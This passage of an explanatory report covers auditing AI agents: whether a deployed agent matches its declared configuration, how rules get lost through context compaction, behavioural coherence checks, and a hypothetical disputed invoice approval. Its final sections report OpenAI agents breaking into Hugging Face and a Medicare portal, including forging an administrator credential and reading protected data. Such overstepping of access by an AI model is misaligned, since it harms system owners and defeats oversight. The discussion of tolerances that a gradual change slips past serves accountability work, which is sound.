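The rule's position in the prompt also mattered. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry. The invoice agent's rule about bank details is therefore safer in its fixed instructions than in its notes. Chen's very short summaries made the problem worse. Violations fell from 28% with a 15-word limit to 7% with a 300-word limit.

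The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. If a harness uses a second model to write summaries, the operator needs to declare that model too. Otherwise, an auditor could verify the core and every tool and still miss the component that removed the rule.

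An agent may lose a rule without seeming to work any worse. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules, one of which banned internet access. When the conversation was compacted into a summary, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth left out about two. Yet for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often made no measurable difference to the score. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

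Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real programming sessions. Compaction was about six times as likely to drop an instruction about how to work or what to leave alone as a description of what to build. They counted rules missing from summaries, and an agent doesn't always break a rule that its summary omits. Even so, a wholesaler that monitored only the number of processed invoices could easily overlook the loss. A complete VET trace would at least let the auditor read the shortened prompt and see that the rule was gone.

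In VET, Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to keep notarisation fast. This would make long traces easier to prove, but each summary would give the agent another chance to lose its rules.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

One unusual run is weak evidence of any of these changes, because an agent can act differently even when nothing about it has changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same request. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other:

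similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer list

If one run reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and approves the payment, while another skips the look-up, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. For arguments, the measure is the share of distinct name-and-value pairs that both calls contain. If two approvals have the same invoice and account, but the amount is "EUR 48,200" in one and "48200.00" in the other, they share two of four pairs and score 0.5.

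The average similarity was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for arguments, while the final text matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Differences in arguments had no clear link to mistakes, and many were as harmless as the two ways of writing the amount. But agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly when their tool sequences were consistent and 61.2% when they weren't. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a skipped look-up than to a reformatted amount.

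In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) asked four models the same 200 questions ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions across ten runs of a question, while Llama 3.1 70B produced 4.2. The four models ranked in the same order of consistency on a set of programming tasks, which suggests that the amount of variation depends partly on the model.

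Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025 with random sampling switched on, so the figures may not apply to the wholesaler's agent, which runs at temperature 0. Each run also started afresh, so the figures show how much variation to expect on one day, but not how an agent changes over months as its memory grows.

Explanations for slower change are more speculative. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes three causes: old material that crowds the prompt, inputs that become less like the model's training data, and a feedback loop in which the agent's past outputs become its later inputs. For example, an invoice agent that once approved a payment without a look-up might later treat that approval as a precedent. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in which an agent saves a clumsy workaround as a skill and keeps using it.

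The same paper suggests measuring drift by converting the agent's memory and a trusted record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between them. This might reveal a note that had gradually changed from "prefers email" to "refuses phone calls". It would probably miss one wrong digit in a bank account number, because the error hardly changes the note's meaning, even though it can send a payment to a thief.

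### Testing behaviour against the declaration

An auditor can also monitor behaviour directly and look for signs that the declared configuration is no longer running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, call this a coherence check. The agent's owner declares a hash of the model's weights, a version and targets such as a response time. A monitor then measures the agent's behaviour over a period, for example its response times and how often it refuses requests. The check fails if any measurement is too far from its usual value:

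|observed − usual| > tolerance

In one example, a trading agent usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 230 milliseconds would pass the check and 280 would fail.

Ramil and colleagues prove that the check detects a changed model if the change moves at least one measurement beyond its tolerance. The guarantee depends almost entirely on this condition, and the proof can't establish how many real substitutions would meet it, which they call an empirical question. They didn't test the check on real agents, and the trading agent and its response times are invented.

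Whether a check detects a change to the invoice agent depends on what it measures. Suppose version 3.2 normally puts 40 of every 1,000 invoices on hold, five of them because of changed bank details. The standard deviation is about 6, so a tolerance of three standard deviations allows 22 to 58 holds. If an engineer deleted the rule about bank details, the number on hold would fall to about 35 and the agent would still pass. The wholesaler would have to process about 14,000 invoices before the expected drop reached three standard deviations.

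A measurement tied to the rule would work much faster. If the agent normally approves only one in 500 invoices with changed bank details, two approvals among five such invoices would happen by chance about once in 25,000 tries. To know which invoices had changed details, the wholesaler would need a source the agent couldn't alter.

Ramil and colleagues suggest monitoring more measurements and using tighter tolerances. Both make substitution harder to hide but cause more false alarms. With 20 independent measurements and a tolerance of three standard deviations, an unchanged agent would fail about 5% of checks. A longer observation period makes the results less noisy but delays the alarm.

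### When an agent with new memories is the same agent

Suppose the wholesaler tested the invoice agent in May, when its memory was empty, and the agent had written 400 notes by 9 June. Whether the May tests still apply depends partly on whether this is the same agent. VET identifies an agent by its configuration, while the coherence check looks for continuity in its behaviour. The two approaches can give different answers, and adding a hash of the memory to the configuration changes them again:

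| What happened | Same agent by configuration | Same agent by configuration and memory | Same agent by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent added a note that affects none of its decisions | yes | no | yes |
| The agent added a note that makes it approve changed bank details | yes | no | no, if the test includes such invoices |
| An engineer deleted the rule and updated the document | no | no | no, if the test includes such invoices |
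| The provider switched to another model that makes the same decisions | yes | yes | yes |
| A former contractor ran an exact copy | yes | yes | yes |

Identity by configuration gives a definite answer that anyone can check by comparing hashes. But it treats agents with different memories as identical, and the experiments on irrelevant notes show that such agents can act very differently. Including the memory would distinguish them, but then an agent that wrote a note after each of 40 invoices would have 40 new identities by the end of the day, and most of the changes wouldn't matter.

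Identity by behaviour ignores harmless changes, which is closer to how people treat a colleague who has learned something new. But it depends on the chosen tests and tolerances, and it can miss gradual change. If an agent's response time rises by 30 milliseconds a month and the tolerance is 45, the check fails in the second month against a fixed baseline, but never fails if the operator resets the baseline every month.

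Neither definition distinguishes the contractor's copy from the original. Ramil and colleagues address this by giving each agent its own key and a signed link to a responsible owner, though a thief could still copy the key. In their scheme, many agents can share the same model hash.

The wholesaler could keep the configuration hash as the agent's name and record a separate hash of its memory with each action. It could then repeat the May tests with the June memory before relying on their results. If it also kept the notes, an auditor could restore the agent's memory as it was at 14:02 on 9 June and run the disputed invoice many times with and without a suspicious note. A large difference in approval rates would be good evidence that the note had changed the agent's behaviour, even though its name, model and tools had stayed the same.

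## Checking a disputed record

An auditor checking the approval of 9 June has to decide which of these methods to use, in what order, and how much evidence is enough. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao adapts a procedure from assurance engagements, the formal reviews in which accountants test an organisation's statements. The auditor decides what the claim means and what would prove it before opening any log, so nobody can adjust the standard of proof to suit the records.

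### Fixing the claim first

Under Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies:

- the policy the agent is supposed to follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it fails the definition, and the auditor doesn't need to read any records to reject it. A claim that meets the definition gets one of three verdicts. It is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and every action conformed. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

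A claim is much harder to support than to contradict. If an agent sent 1,000 emails in March, a single email that broke the policy contradicts the claim that they all followed it. Supporting the claim requires evidence that all 1,000 followed the policy and that the agent sent no others that month.

Zhao proves that the agent's own log can't supply that evidence. March could have gone two ways. In one case, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In the other, it also sent *c* without approval and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one case and "contradicted" in the other, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

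The proof assumes that the party under audit may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent record-keepers are accurate. A supplier who suspects the wholesaler of writing entries after the loss wouldn't accept that the wholesaler never invents actions. The auditor would then need an outside record just to establish that the approval took place.

One of Zhao's six sample claims is directly about identity: "The deployed agent is the one we documented." To check it, the auditor compares identifiers from the record of the run with the versions in force. These identifiers must cover the model, its tool definitions, and each control in the surrounding system, such as an approval gate that holds an action until a person accepts it. An operator may have no standard place to document some of these. Zhao notes that NIST's draft documentation templates of July 2026 cover only datasets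 and models, and leave whole systems to future work.

### The email missing from a signed log

Zhao demonstrates the method on an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Zhao rewrites this as the auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires the authorisation server to have issued a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a person to have approved that permission in advance. This claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch.

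Three parties write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs permissions, and a mail gateway logs deliveries.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any address | undecidable, because a configuration contains no emails |
| All three logs agree on an email's recipient and attachment, and the approval came first | this email met the policy |
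| The agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but a complete server log has no permission | this email broke the policy, so the claim about March is contradicted |
| The agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | undecidable for this email |
| The gateway delivered four emails, but the agent's signed log contains three | undecidable for the fourth email |

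The signed log in the last row passes verification, but the sender of the fourth email still cannot be determined because the agent's account is shared. Identifying the sender would require the gateway's identifier for the sending program, which is missing.

The server log is lost, so a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed. Reporting a violation would therefore be an error. Zhao advises reporting the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

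This restraint gives an operator with something to hide a reason to lose a log rather than keep it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record has a gap. One option is for the decision rule to count the gap against whoever had agreed to keep the record. The method as a whole is also untested, though Zhao proposes a trial that would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the wrong verdicts.

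### Checking the approval of INV-20871

The finance director's doubt about whether the agent really approved the payment is too vague to audit. A usable claim would be: "In the session that ended at 14:02:31 on 9 June 2026, invoice-agent/3.2, running on M-2026-05, approved payment of INV-20871." The policy is version 3.2 of the configuration, and the scope is every action in that session. Each of the four identity questions needs its own decision rule:

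| Question | Supported if | Contradicted if |
|---|---|---|
| Was the key in the right hands? | another team's login record matches the registered machine | the request came from a different machine |
| Did configuration 3.2 run? | identifiers from the run match 3.2 for instructions, tools and controls | any of them differs |
| Did M-2026-05 answer? | evidence that the provider couldn't have faked links the reply to M-2026-05 | the provider's own record names another model |
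| Was the behaviour normal for 3.2? | 3.2 takes the same actions in at least 5% of repeated runs | it takes them in fewer than 5% |

The rule for the model gives more weight to a provider's admission that it ran a different model than to its confirmation that it ran the right one. A provider has little reason to make a false admission, but a dishonest provider would always confirm the right name.

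The auditor starts on 10 July with the cheapest checks. The findings below are invented, like the payment itself.

Checking the signature, account and time takes a few minutes. All three log entries have valid signatures, and both links in the hash chain match. The payment system, which a separate team runs, logged the same request from the machine registered for the agent's harness, within a second of the time in the entry. This supports the claim about the key. But if the supplier suspects the whole company, not just the team that runs the agent, the verdict would be undecidable, because both records come from the company and no outsider held a checkpoint of the log.

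The auditor has to email the provider to check the "model" field, because the harness didn't save the provider's responses. The provider keeps its own copies of the prompts, the replies and the names of the models that answered for only 30 days, and the auditor's request arrives on day 31, after the provider has deleted them.

To check the "agent" and "config" fields, the auditor hashes the file that the wholesaler presents as version 3.2. The hash matches the one in the entry, `7be1...c4`, and the file contains the rule about bank details. But the file contains only the instructions, and no identifier from the run covers the tool definitions, the harness or its permission checks, so the auditor can't fully apply Zhao's rule for a documented agent.

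The "tool" and "args" fields lead to the supplier database, which the IT department runs and which has its own log:

```
14:02:17  update_supplier   account ...9035 -> ...4417   svc-payables
14:02:24  look_up_supplier  account ...4417              svc-payables
```

The agent's signed log has no entry matching the first line, which put the fraudulent account on file. As with the fourth email, the account name doesn't show whether the agent or a person was responsible. But only a second log could reveal the change. Zhao cites Dai and colleagues' experiment, in which a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28 omissions and false entries.

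The trace is too short to identify a model, but the auditor can still look for behavior that is unusual for the agent. The agent processed 40 invoices on 9 June, and this was the only one whose account on file changed during the session. The update is therefore suspicious, but this doesn't show who made it.

Re-execution takes more resources than any other check, and an exact re-execution is impossible because M-2026-05 is a closed model and nobody saved the prompts. The auditor can instead rebuild the session with version 3.2's instructions, a test copy of the database and the original invoice file, which could have contained hidden instructions to change the account. In 200 runs of the rebuilt session with ...4417 already on file, the agent approves the payment 194 times. In another 200 runs with ...9035 on file, it puts the invoice on hold every time and never calls `update_supplier`.

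Approving the payment after a matching look-up is therefore normal for version 3.2. Changing the account isn't. If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent runs, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 runs, that is about 1.5%, well under the 5% in the decision rule. The verdict on behaviour now depends on who sent one database request. The rebuilt session is an imperfect copy because it lacks the agent's notes from June and runs on the service as it is in July.

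### The four verdicts

| Question | Verdict on 10 July | Missing record | Effect of the provider's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the key in the right hands? | supported, if the payment team's log is trustworthy | none | none |
| Did configuration 3.2 run? | undecidable | identifiers from the run for tools, harness and permission checks | would show the instructions and tool definitions, but not the permission checks |
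| Did M-2026-05 answer? | undecidable | an attestation receipt or a proof from 9 June | would reveal a fallback, but not a secret substitution |
| Was the behaviour normal for 3.2? | undecidable | the database's identifier for the program that sent `update_supplier` | would show whether the model had asked for the update |

Asking the provider two days earlier would probably have settled the question about behaviour. If one of the model's replies contained a request for `update_supplier`, the agent changed the account, which contradicts the claim of normal behaviour. If none did, a person or another program probably made the change, and the agent approved the payment because the details matched.

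An auditor with no reason to suspect the provider may accept its word about the model. This is reasonable for a reputable developer, but the auditor should report it as an assumption. The verdicts also do not settle whether the wholesaler must pay its supplier again. Zhao separates the verdicts from legal responsibility, and the contract may put the loss on the wholesaler whatever the agent did.

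### Two attributions from 2026

Investigators identified the attacker in the Hugging Face intrusion by comparing records that different parties had written. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, the internal store from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software, but nobody yet had reason to connect this activity with the intrusion.

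According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July in files that the agents had left in an account at an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. These three matches led the companies to make the connection four days after the disclosure and nine days after the compromise began on 11 July.

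These matches identified a company's systems but not individual agents. OpenAI had deliberately given many of its agents one shared Artifactory credential, so a login could not distinguish them. On 26 August, the research institute METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, not the one or two in earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had asked METR and its partner Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. For related activity in May and June, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account.

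The incident also shows why a record should name the model behind each action. An internal research model carried out the main attack, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took smaller steps. One of them used a credential from the agents' shared message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found a signing key and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used these to create a new administrator credential, which passed the signature check and was accepted by Artifactory, although the agents had no right to it.

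A service's name misled people too. The agents had used an outside system labelled CyberGym, the name of a known cybersecurity test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face corrected its description on 30 July because an unknown third party had set up the system and chosen the label.

In the Medicare case, the system's owner had noticed nothing, so there was no second investigation to compare. OpenAI's agent got into the statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI says it learned of the access only in August. According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after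 a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

OpenAI then took another four weeks to notify Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company sent the notice to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it about 36 hours later.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
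|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| OpenAI connected it to its agents | 20 July | by 12 August |
| The owner learned who was responsible | 20 July | 10 to 11 September |
| Time from access to the owner's knowledge | 9 days | about 12 weeks |

Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness OpenAI had described was real. The confirmation doesn't show who used it, so the attribution in the published timeline rests mainly on OpenAI's records. An admission that damages the company making it is more credible than a denial would be, but a matching log from the portal would have helped. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

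OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. The government has accepted a recommendation to make reporting mandatory and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The proposed rules would require "rapid" disclosure, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. This would shorten the wait for a notice only after a company had found the incident in its own records.

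### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. According to Zhao, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product under Annex I. An agent that only checks invoices may fall outside both groups.

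Article 12 requires recording but, as Zhao points out, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. This leaves most identity questions open. A harness could log every event automatically and still record only the model it requested, under a shared account, in a log that nobody outside the company sees. Two logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, may add detail, but both were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

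Zhao recommends that standards name a second writer, such as a gateway or an authorisation server, for every kind of consequential action. Zhao also recommends that operators routinely compare the two records. To protect privacy, the second record should contain only the fields the decision rule needs.

Choosing those fields takes care. AIMS, an agent-identity proposal adopted by an IETF working group, requires a log to include the requested action but doesn't require the arguments that determine its effect. The wholesaler's log could meet that requirement by recording that the agent had called `approve_payment`, even if it left out the bank account that received the money.
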